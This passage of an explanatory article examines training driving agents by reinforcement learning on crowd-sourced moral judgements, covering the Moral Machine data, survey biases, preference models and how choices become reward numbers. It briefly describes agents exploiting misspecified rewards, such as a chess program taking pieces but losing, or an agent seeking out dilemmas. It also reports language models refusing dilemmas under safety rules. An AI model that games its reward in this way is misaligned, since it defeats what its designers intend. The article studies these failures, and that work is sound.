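# Training a reinforcement learning agent on human moral judgements: how learned ethical policies go wrong and how to check them

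## What does it mean to train a driving agent on people's moral judgements?

The software that steers and brakes an autonomous vehicle may at some point face a dilemma, in which every available action harms someone. It will then do something, whether or not anybody planned it. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, propose letting the public decide what the car does. They collect many people's choices in imagined dilemmas, fit a function that gives higher scores to the outcomes people tend to prefer, and train a driving program to earn high scores. They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring in larger totals.

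In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without producing a formal specification that a machine could follow, so they propose aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas instead.

### Reinforcement learning at a pedestrian crossing

*Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides the world into an agent, the program that makes decisions, and its environment, which is everything else. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces the problem to three signals passed between them: states, actions and rewards.

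Suppose a program, the agent, is driving a car towards a pedestrian crossing as someone steps off the kerb. The state is the information the agent acts on: the car's speed and lane position, the distance to the crossing, the colour of the signal, and the pedestrian's position. The state must include anything about the past that matters for the future, so it also needs the pedestrian's direction and speed. The actions are the agent's options, here braking, holding speed, or steering left or right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and formally it assigns a probability to every action in every state. The reward is a number the agent receives after an action and learns to accumulate.

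Braking costs a little now and pays off later. To take account of that, the agent maximises the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Suppose, for example, that holding speed earns +1 for progress in each of the next two steps and then −100 for hitting the pedestrian, while braking earns −1 for the jolt, 0 while the car waits and +1 when it moves off. With γ at 0.9, holding speed is worth 1 + 0.9 − 81 = −79.1 and braking is worth −1 + 0 + 0.81 = −0.19, so the agent brakes. With γ at 0, only the first reward counts, so the agent drives on because +1 is higher than −1.

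That example simply assumed its rewards, but choosing them is difficult in practice because an agent maximises the reward it actually gets, whatever its designers intended. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces as well as for winning. The program might find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

Designers of driving agents usually set reward values by hand. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite a survey of published driving rewards in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1000. They see no principled way to choose a value, or to decide how much worse a collision is when it involves a child. They also cite a study in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a reward that worked, even in a toy world of sixteen squares. Rigley and colleagues propose taking the values from mathematical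 models that specialists already rely on, such as ecologists' models of animal populations. A rival proposal is to learn moral rewards from ordinary people's choices. This requires a great many choices.

### The Moral Machine

Much of this work draws on the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies or territories.

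A visitor to the site sees pictures of two possible outcomes of an accident in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills the other. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that include a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" with one click.

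Nine factors vary from one dilemma to the next:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- women or men
- young or old
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Dilemmas come in sessions of thirteen. Each session has two dilemmas focused on each of the first six factors and one that is entirely random, while the last three factors vary at random throughout. The generator can produce about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor will hardly ever see the same one twice. The 39.61 million decisions average about one and a half per possible dilemma, but they are spread unevenly, and some dilemmas drew more than 2,000 answers. Counting votes separately for each dilemma would therefore leave most cases with almost no evidence, so researchers need a function that generalizes from the dilemmas people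 judged to those they did not.

Awad and colleagues built the site to find out what the public expects of such cars. They caution that their visitors selected themselves and that the pictures leave no doubt about who will die. They also write that the public's preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. Noothigattu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Moral Machine, went further by using the data to automate decisions. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) singles out this step from describing choices to making them, and asks how anyone could know whether the resulting decision is moral.

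### From clicks to a driving policy

Each click is a pairwise comparison: one person's choice between two outcomes side by side. The next stage is to turn a pile of comparisons into scores. A common tool is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring outcome A to outcome B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

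Suppose 75% of people choose A. The odds are then 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, and solving the formula for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln 3, about 1.1. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90% share gives ln 9, about 2.2. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, since the formula depends only on their difference.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is related to Bradley-Terry and treats each person's valuation of an outcome as a score plus random noise from a bell curve. Under their settings, the same 75% share corresponds to a difference of about 0.67, so a score of 1.1 can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced it.

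Researchers score outcomes that nobody has judged by building the score from features. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives each type of character a weight, adds up the weights of everyone in a group, and subtracts one penalty if saving the group requires a swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. With illustrative weights of 0.5 per person and a swerve penalty of 0.3, saving three people by swerving scores 1.2 and saving one by staying on course scores 0.5. The difference of 0.7 corresponds to a prediction that about 67% of people would swerve. The full list of weights, called a preference vector, summarizes a person's or a group's choices.

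Somebody must then decide whose preference vector the car uses. Agrawal and colleagues pool the answers and fit one set of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues fit a model to each voter, then merge the 1.3 million models into one. Awad and colleagues compute a vector for each country. Pooling is also a choice about how to combine people's preferences, and it gives more influence to those who answered more dilemmas.

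The fourth stage turns scores into reward. A reward model is a function fitted to human judgements that supplies the reward during training. It has to accept states and actions, whereas the survey asked about outcomes. In one of their exercises, Sutton and Barto ask at what level to define a driver's actions: the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, the twitches of the driver's muscles, or the choice of where to go. Moral Machine visitors judged something close to "kill these two or those three". A driving program adjusts its steering and brakes many times a second, so an engineer has to supply the link between a small turn of the wheel and a group of casualties. The learned score also has to be combined with ordinary concerns such as progress and safety. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), for instance, gives it a weight of 0.7 against 0.3 for a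 hand-written safety term, though no survey respondent chose those weights.

The agent then trains in a simulator, where the reward model scores its actions and the algorithm raises the probability of those that led to a better return than expected. Last, engineers put the policy into a vehicle, where sensors supply the state and a rule must determine when the moral component takes over from normal driving. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their moral component only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and no legal constraint decides it.

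### Predicting, choosing, and learning over many steps

Predicting people's choices, choosing actions by a score fitted to those choices, and training an agent on that score with reinforcement learning are separate tasks. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

The most developed work is on prediction. Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. They fitted their models to 80% of the data and measured held-out agreement, the share of human choices, unseen in fitting, that a model predicts correctly. A model with only weights on characters reached 71.9%. Adding penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing raised this to 75.6%, and further rules about age, species and other contrasts raised it to 76.8%, level with a neural network. Disagreement between people limits how high these figures can go. If 75% of people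 choose A in a dilemma, no single answer can be right more than 75% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues put the ceiling at 80.4%, which is slightly too high because they computed it on the same data that it summarises. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, also predict choices. They infer the values of individuals and of their groups together, so that they can learn more from a few answers by one person. Both are works of psychology, and neither puts a model in control of a car.

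A system that chooses by a fitted score computes the score of each available outcome and picks the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model, the top-scoring outcome is also a winner under any voting method that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and that never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting methods meet those conditions. Choosing this way involves no reinforcement learning, but it does turn a forecast about people into a fixed choice. If the forecast is that 75% of people would choose A, the car does A every time, just as it would at 51%.

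An agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its return over many steps also learns what to do in the seconds before a dilemma, whereas a system that chooses by score only picks among the options once the dilemma has arisen. The car at the crossing might learn to slow down early and avoid the dilemma altogether. Its earlier actions help determine which situations arise, but the people who clicked on pictures of the final moment did not judge those actions. When an episode lasts only one decision, this difference disappears, and the agent just learns to pick the option with the highest reward.

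Much of the existing work is close to that simple case. Each scenario in the study by Mbrice and colleagues is a single decision. In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore fit a Bradley-Terry model to Moral Machine choices and pass the results to an agent that moves around a small grid and can flip a switch to divert a trolley. Their episodes contain one or two decisions, and the agent uses the fitted numbers as degrees of belief in moral theories, not as its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed papers from before January 2024 and found many abstract grid worlds and few test settings shared between teams. The papers mostly compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics. The evidence about predicting people's choices therefore covers millions of decisions, but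 there is little evidence about long sequences of driving actions under a reward learned from those choices.

### Where errors can enter

Each stage between the survey and the road can add an error of its own, and the later stages inherit it.

| Stage | Error that can enter |
|---|---|
| Collecting choices | The people who answer may differ from the people whom the car will affect, and a quick click may not match their considered view. |
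| Fitting scores | A score records how often people preferred an outcome but not their reasons or the strength of their conviction. |
| Combining people | An average of opposed groups can yield a set of preferences that nobody holds. |
| Turning scores into reward | Reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designers want, can arise from the scale of the scores or from the terms that engineers add to them. |
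| Training the policy | Overoptimisation can occur, which means training so hard on an imperfect reward that the real goal gets worse while the reward improves. |
| Putting the policy in a vehicle | Distribution shift, a difference between the cases behind the fitted model and the cases it meets in use, can make the scores unreliable on a real road. |

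## What do crowd-sourced moral choices measure, and whose are they?

How useful the Moral Machine is as training data depends on what its visitors preferred, who they were, and whether one click under the site's rules reflects a view they would stand by.

### The strongest and weakest preferences

Awad and colleagues summarise each of the nine factors in a single number, the average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that visitors spared younger characters minus the probability that they spared older ones, averaged over everything else that varied. An effect of 0 means the factor made no difference on average, and an effect of 1 means it determined every choice. The effect for age is 0.49. Visitors spare exactly one group in each dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and visitors must have spared the younger characters about 75% of the time.

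The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were even stronger than the preference based on age. The preference for people crossing legally came after age, followed by those for people of higher social status, fit people over large ones, and women over men. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were the weakest. Estimates for individual countries mostly lie between 0 and 0.3 for sparing women and between 0.2 and 0.5 for sparing people of higher status.

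Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The probability that visitors spared a girl was 0.15 higher than the probability that they spared an adult man or woman. Babies in strollers were the most likely to be spared, and criminals were less likely to be spared than dogs.

These effects kept the same direction and order whether visitors used phones or desktop computers, and when the researchers counted only each visitor's first complete session. The effects were larger among visitors who opened the written description of a dilemma, which suggests that the pictures alone left some people unsure who was in them.

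Visitors' backgrounds had little effect on their choices. Awad and colleagues analysed 492,921 people who had filled in an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

### Differences between countries

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effects, and let an algorithm group the countries whose effects were most alike. Three clusters emerged:

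- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters moderately preferred people crossing legally and weakly preferred pedestrians.

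The differences between countries correlate with data collected independently of the site. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Countries that differed more from the United States in the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes, also tended to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a correlation of 0.49. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data capture something real, and random clicking would not produce them. But the correlations cannot show that the effect sizes are accurate, which a reward model requires.

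The clusters also show little about how strong each preference is. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each effect to show how far a country stood from the average country. A country with a low score on sparing the young therefore leans towards sparing them less than the average country does, but it may still favour the young. The amount of evidence also varies widely between countries, from 101 respondents to 448,125.

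### Who answered

About 2.3 million people took part, and roughly 586,000 gave usable information about themselves. Of these, 71% were men, 27% were women and 2% chose "other". Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues tested how much this matters for the American respondents by post-stratification, which gives extra weight to answers from groups underrepresented in the sample. Suppose a sample is 70% men, 60% of the men and 80% of the women choose outcome A, and the population is half women. The raw share for A is 66%, and the reweighted share is 70%. The researchers reweighted the American data by gender, age, income and education to match the American Community Survey, a large government survey. All the effects kept their direction and order except the one for passengers against pedestrians, the second smallest of the nine.

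That is reassuring about the ranking of preferences in the United States. But reweighting can correct only for recorded traits, not for whatever leads a person to seek out a website about fatal crashes. It also assumes that the few older women who visited the site answered as other older women would.

Awad and colleagues add that their sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, technically minded people who will buy driverless cars first. This is a reasonable defence of using the sample to predict what buyers will accept, but a weaker defence of using it to decide whom a car hits, because most people in a car's path did not buy it. The analysis by age also leaves out anyone under 15 or over 75, although the youngest and oldest pedestrians have the most at stake in the age preference.

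### Adding an option to treat people equally

A visitor who thought a car should ignore age had no option to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have that option. They recruited samples in the United States and Britain that roughly matched each population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed responses from 2,352 people. A random half had to choose which group to save, for instance killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other half could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

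When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people, and it was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

The forced answers favour the same choices as the Moral Machine's, and Bigman and Gray count them as a replication, but the effect sizes differ greatly. In the forced answers, 87.7% favoured women, an effect of about 0.75, whereas the effect in most Moral Machine countries is below 0.3. This is probably because Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, while the Moral Machine varied several factors at once and gave people other grounds for choosing. An engineer who fitted weights to the two sets of answers would get very different numbers for the same preference.

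In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues argue that the third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't contain the word "kill". They say an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but when some people were crossing the road illegally, 53.1% now preferred to spare those who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording clearly affects the results, but not enough to remove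 the majorities on gender, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors could express equality by ignoring age in all their answers. They write that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared, but this would have happened only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose 51% of answers come from people who ignore age and therefore spare the young half the time, while the other 49% come from people who always spare the young. The young then survive in 25.5% + 49% = 74.5% of dilemmas, which gives an effect of 0.49, the same as the Moral Machine figure. An average effect of this size is therefore compatible with a narrow majority who think that age should not count.

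The reply's best evidence comes from a part of the site whose results the researchers had not published before. After thirteen dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor, and set how much each should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving. For species, number of lives, age and legality, most people leaned to one side. Visitors' choices in the dilemmas had favoured high-status characters, but on the status slider they asked for equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices reveal a bias that these people would not want a car to act on.

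The sliders also have a weakness, because each one started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference based on the answers just given. For example, someone who had spared the young saw the age slider already set towards the young. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with only the people who had moved the slider in question, but the starting point may still have influenced where those people stopped.

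Together, the two studies give little support for including gender, fitness or status in a reward as things the public wants a car to weigh. Both find support for saving more lives. They disagree about age, but because they differ in sample, wording and starting point, we can't tell which of these differences explains the disagreement.

Awad and colleagues also restricted their scenarios by assuming that the car identifies every character correctly and predicts with certainty who will die, which they concede is technologically unrealistic. A later section covers how judgements change under risk. Bigman and Gray note that a car can treat lives equally simply by not detecting age or status, so equal treatment is also the easiest policy to build. When they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features.

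Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, changed the format further in a survey of Australian adults. The survey dropped choices based on age and other personal traits, told respondents who was legally at fault, and let them ask the car to pick at random among the justifiable outcomes. It also included injuries, which the Moral Machine never offered as an alternative to deaths. In one scenario, a pallet falls from a truck, and the car can let its passenger die, kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or badly injure one in full protective gear. Respondents favoured causing an injury over a death.

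### Undecided people

People may refuse both options because they want equal treatment or because they cannot decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) measured how often people cannot decide and what happens when they are forced to choose. In fifteen questions, participants chose which of two patients, described by age, drinking and number of young dependants, should get the only available kidney. One group of 62 people could also answer "flip a coin", while a second group of 60 had to choose a patient.

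The first group flipped a coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. Survey designers often assume that such people have no leaning, so that forcing them to choose just adds an equal number of votes to each side. McElfresh and colleagues could test this by comparing how often each group chose the more popular patient:

| How the answers are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group forced to choose | 83% |
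| Group with a coin, coin flips left out | 89% |
| Group with a coin, each flip split evenly between the patients | 77% |

Neither way of treating the coin flips reproduces the forced-choice result, and both differences are statistically significant. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flippers would have chosen the more popular patient if they had been forced to choose. So the coin-flippers did have a leaning but preferred not to act on it.

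In one case, two patients who need the same kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin did so. A model fitted to the forced choices would learn that one drink a week decides who gets the kidney. The Moral Machine's minor factors could also be tie-breakers, and forced choices alone cannot show whether they are.

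McElfresh and colleagues then studied why people are undecided, with 132 people in each group and 40 questions per person. They wrote a separate mathematical model for each of several possible reasons, including that the two patients seem nearly equal and that both seem highly deserving. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the near-equality model gave the best predictions for 29 and the highly-deserving model for 22. The standard logit model, the family to which Bradley-Terry belongs, was best for only 5. Each fit used twenty answers, so the ranking is rough, but no single explanation of indecision fits everybody. A designer who adds an "undecided" button to a driving survey will still have to find out what people mean by it.

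### Would people give the same answer again?

The Moral Machine can't show whether its visitors would repeat their answers, because hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, again using decisions about who should get a kidney. They asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, sometimes with the patients' sides swapped and their features reordered. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

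When almost everyone agreed about a pair, individuals were also consistent at least 99% of the time. On the four pairs that divided people, participants gave their most common answer in only 86% to 90% of sessions. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Someone who gives the same answer in 86% of sessions will give different answers in two sessions about 24% of the time, since either session may be the exception.

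These inconsistent answers do not seem to come from carelessness. In the second study, people took a median of 8 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds over answers that matched it. They were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were close in priority. Answers to these close cases are the most useful for teaching a model where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they are also the least reliable.

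Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person, from different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models of different sessions agreed only 88% of the time.

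The effect of this wavering on a driving reward depends on how the designer uses the answers. In a large pool, random wavering mostly cancels out, but it makes preferences look weaker than they are. If, hypothetically, 75% of people lean towards A and each answer has a 14% chance of going against the person's actual leaning, a survey will show only 68% for A. Wavering does more damage to methods that model each voter separately, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, because one person gives too few answers for the errors to cancel.

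These samples were small and mostly American, and no driving was involved. The nearest evidence on trolley-style cases is a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), cited by Boerstler and colleagues, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. That range is similar, so people probably change their minds about driving dilemmas too, but someone still needs to run the repeated test on them.

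### Language models as respondents

A language model can answer ten thousand dilemmas in one run, so it could replace survey respondents at lower cost if its answers matched theirs. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 language model configurations, computed the same nine effects for each, and measured the distance to the human results. The distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so 0 would be a perfect match.

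Larger models made choices closer to people's, but a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was only about 21% closer on average. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that work through a problem at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Takemoto relied on outside estimates of size for the commercial models, and 95% of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

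All of this concerns the worldwide average. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing countries in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. They told three older models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Brazilian, a Korean or a conservative, and compared the answers with those of matching human groups. The table gives some of the distances between the models' answers and the human ones.

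| Model | No persona | Western | Eastern | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

A distance of 0.85 across nine factors means a typical miss of about 0.28 on each one (0.85 divided by 3, the square root of nine). That is more than half the size of the human preference for the young, which is 0.49. GPT-4o was the closest of the three models without a persona, so even the best match was poor. Naming a nationality brought all three models closer to the corresponding people, but "Western" and "Eastern" each combine ten countries, so a good match with either group is little evidence of a good match with any one country.

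Conservative and progressive people gave similar answers on the Moral Machine, and both favoured high-status characters, but GPT-4o reversed that preference when given a progressive persona. It seems to have produced a caricature of a progressive. This error is more worrying because a researcher who used GPT-4o to fill gaps in a survey would record a political split that the human data do not contain.

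Models also fail to answer, but not in the same way as people. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models frequently refused to answer the dilemmas at first because of their safety mechanisms. These refusals come from a developer's rules, so they can't replace the coin flips that McElfresh and colleagues counted.

Better models may close much of the remaining gap between their predictions and the crowd's average choices. But that average comes from a self-selected, mostly male group of visitors who had no way to choose equal treatment. A model that matched it perfectly would reproduce those faults, and it could provide new evidence about human preferences only where researchers had checked it against answers to a better survey.

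## What is lost when choices are turned into reward numbers?

Even a better survey, with representative respondents and an option to treat people equally, would collect choices, but an agent trains on numerical rewards. Converting choices into rewards requires assumptions that aren't in the survey data, and an engineer can make them without noticing.

### One ranking, many sets of scores

Suppose everyone agrees that no harm is better than an injury and that an injury is better than a death. Suppose also that one model scores these outcomes 0, −1 and −2, and another scores them 0, −1 and −50. Both models reproduce every choice between two of the outcomes.

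Suppose a car must either injure someone for certain or try a manoeuvre that has a 10% chance of killing them and otherwise harms nobody. The agent multiplies each score by its probability and compares the resulting expected scores. Under the first model, the manoeuvre scores 0.1 × −2 = −0.2, which is better than the injury's −1, so the car tries the manoeuvre. Under the second model, the manoeuvre scores −5, so the car injures the person instead. To avoid a certain injury, the car would accept up to a 50% chance of killing someone under the first model, but only up to 2% under the second.

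More choices of the same kind would not help. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can separate two reward functions that produce the same preferences. They add that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The two models above meet this condition in a system that only picks between outcomes that are certain, but not once the outcomes become uncertain. Moral Machine visitors knew exactly who would die in each picture. In traffic this is almost never known, and a car's speed and lane position change the chances of a collision from moment to moment.

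### Agreement in place of severity

The Bradley-Terry model produces magnitudes, but it bases them on how many people agree. Suppose 99% of people prefer no harm to an injury and 99.9% prefer no harm to a death (again illustrative). With no harm at 0, the formula puts injury at −ln 99, about −4.6, and death at −ln 999, about −6.9. Death then counts as only one and a half times as bad as an injury. An agent using these scores would accept up to a 67% chance of death (4.6 divided by 6.9) to avoid a certain injury, although nobody in the survey expressed that view. The gap between the two scores comes entirely from the few people who did not prefer no harm.

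The few respondents who chose the worse outcome may have clicked on the wrong picture. If 1% of respondents click at random, half of them will pick the worse outcome, so agreement can't rise above 99.5%. A single comparison can then produce a gap between scores of at most about 5.3, however terrible the outcome. If everyone agrees, no finite gap fits best, because the fit keeps improving as the scores move further apart. The final gap then depends on when the engineer stops the fitting, or on how heavily the fitting procedure penalises large numbers.

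Asking people to choose directly between an injury and a death would expose part of the problem. The scores above differ by 2.3, which predicts that 91% of people prefer an injury to a death. If the survey finds 99% instead, the three results do not fit on one scale. A 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.6, so two such gaps would put death at −9.2, and 99.99% of people would then have to prefer no harm to death. Distinguishing 99.99% from 99.9% takes something like ten thousand answers, because even in a sample that large the expected number of dissenters only changes from about ten to about one.

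Noothigattu and colleagues raise a similar objection to a system for matching kidney donors with patients, which another team developed in parallel with theirs. Its designers asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient, fitted a weight to each type, and added up the weights to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times the old one's. As Noothigattu and colleagues note, this does not mean that treating the young patient is nine times as valuable to society.

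The overall size of Bradley-Terry scores also depends on how consistently people answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) notes that multiplying all the rewards in such a model by a constant has the same effect as changing how random people's answers are. Distracted respondents will therefore produce smaller scores than attentive respondents with the same values.

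This does no harm if the car chooses by the learned score alone, since shrinking all the scores equally does not change which option scores highest. But driving rewards usually have several terms. Suppose the learned score favours option A by 1.1, the gap for 75% agreement, and a hand-written safety term favours option B by 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A gains 0.77 and B gains 0.60, so the car chooses A. If wavering had lowered the recorded agreement to 68%, as in the example in the previous section, the learned gap would be only 0.75. A would then gain 0.53, and the car would choose B even though people's leanings were the same.

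Mbrice and colleagues, who use those two weights, rescale the learned rewards before mixing them in. They subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation (a measure of spread), and cut off anything below −3 or above 3. Rescaling removes the effect of uniformly smaller scores, but the score for a given harm now depends on which other scenarios the agent has met. The cut-off also erases differences between rare, severe outcomes, so one four standard deviations below the average and one ten below both score −3. After weighting, the learned term can add or subtract at most 2.1. An optional rule, off by default, subtracts 100 for swerving into a pedestrian, which is more than the raters' judgements could ever offset.

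### Asking about risk

Questions with risky options would supply much of the missing information. A survey could offer a choice between a certain injury and some chance of death, with no harm otherwise, and vary that chance until respondents split evenly. Health economists use a version of this method, called the standard gamble, to value states of illness. If respondents split evenly at a 2% chance of death, the injury must score the same as 0.02 times death, so death is 50 times as bad as the injury. If they split evenly at 50%, death is only twice as bad.

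This works because an even split means the two options score equally in the Bradley-Terry model, however random the answers are. Distracted respondents would make the switch from one option to the other more gradual, but they wouldn't necessarily move the point where the two are level. Researchers no longer have to infer severity from tiny numbers of dissenters.

But the method assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, and small probabilities are hard to judge. A respondent who treats 0.1% and 0.01% as about the same could change the score for death by a factor of ten. "Injury" also needs a precise definition, since people would answer very differently for a bruise and a paralysed leg. The even split describes the group and may hide people with very different tolerances for risk, which the next section discusses.

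Surveys can also measure relative severity by asking about numbers of people, such as how many injuries would be as bad as one death. The Moral Machine does this a little, because its groups vary in size. If visitors split evenly between saving one person and saving three dogs, a score that adds up characters must give a person three times the weight of a dog. However, no group has more than five members. If most people would still save one person over five dogs, the survey has no even split to fix the ratio, and the model must estimate it from rates of agreement. Asking about both risks and numbers would be a useful check, because the two methods rest on different assumptions. If they gave very different ratios, neither would be safe to use in a reward.

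### Where zero lies

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change any choice between outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues care only about the order of the scores, so they leave a constant term out of their model. That is sensible for a system that picks among the options in front of it, but an agent that learns over a whole trip also needs rewards that reflect how a dilemma compares with an uneventful drive, which Moral Machine visitors never judged.

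In the dilemma from the first section, three people are in the car's path and one is in the other lane. Each person has a weight of 0.5, and swerving carries a penalty of 0.3. Engineers can still define the reward differently. One gives points for the people saved, as Agrawal and colleagues do in their model of people's choices, and another takes points away for the people killed.

| Outcome | Points for people saved | Points lost for people killed |
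|---|---|---|
| Swerve: three saved, one killed | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Stay on course: one saved, three killed | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Trip with no dilemma | 0 | 0 |

Swerving leads by 0.7 in both columns, so both versions predict the same choice, as they do for every other dilemma in the survey. But the last row ranks differently in the two columns. In the first, a fatal accident scores higher than a trip on which nobody was in danger, so an agent trained on those numbers would have a reason to seek out dilemmas.

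The zero point also matters when the survey shows short clips of driving and the reward model scores every step. If both clips last ten steps, adding 1 to the reward for each step adds 10 to both totals, so the comparison doesn't change. But real trips differ in length, so the same change adds 100 to a 100-step trip and 60 to a 60-step trip, which can alter which trip is best. Knox and colleagues prove that when an agent's choices can lead to trips of different lengths, the standard model of such comparisons may fail to recover a reward under which the right policies are best, even from unlimited data.

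Other changes to a reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a known example, potential shaping, in which a designer assigns a number Φ to every state, with Φ = 0 where the trip ends. The designer adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same whatever the car does, so the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to every step can change the best policy when trips can end at different times.

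An engineer can set the zero point by convention, giving a trip without harm a score of 0 and every harm a negative score. The gamble questions fit this convention well because one of their possible outcomes is that nobody is harmed.

### Scoring a stretch of driving

Another difficulty is that the standard model assumes people compare clips only by the rewards inside them. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car is moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the other, the car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. Nothing bad has happened yet in the first clip, so its rewards add up to more, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

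Their alternative assumes that people judge how far the driving fell short of the best that was possible. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have certain results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from the end)

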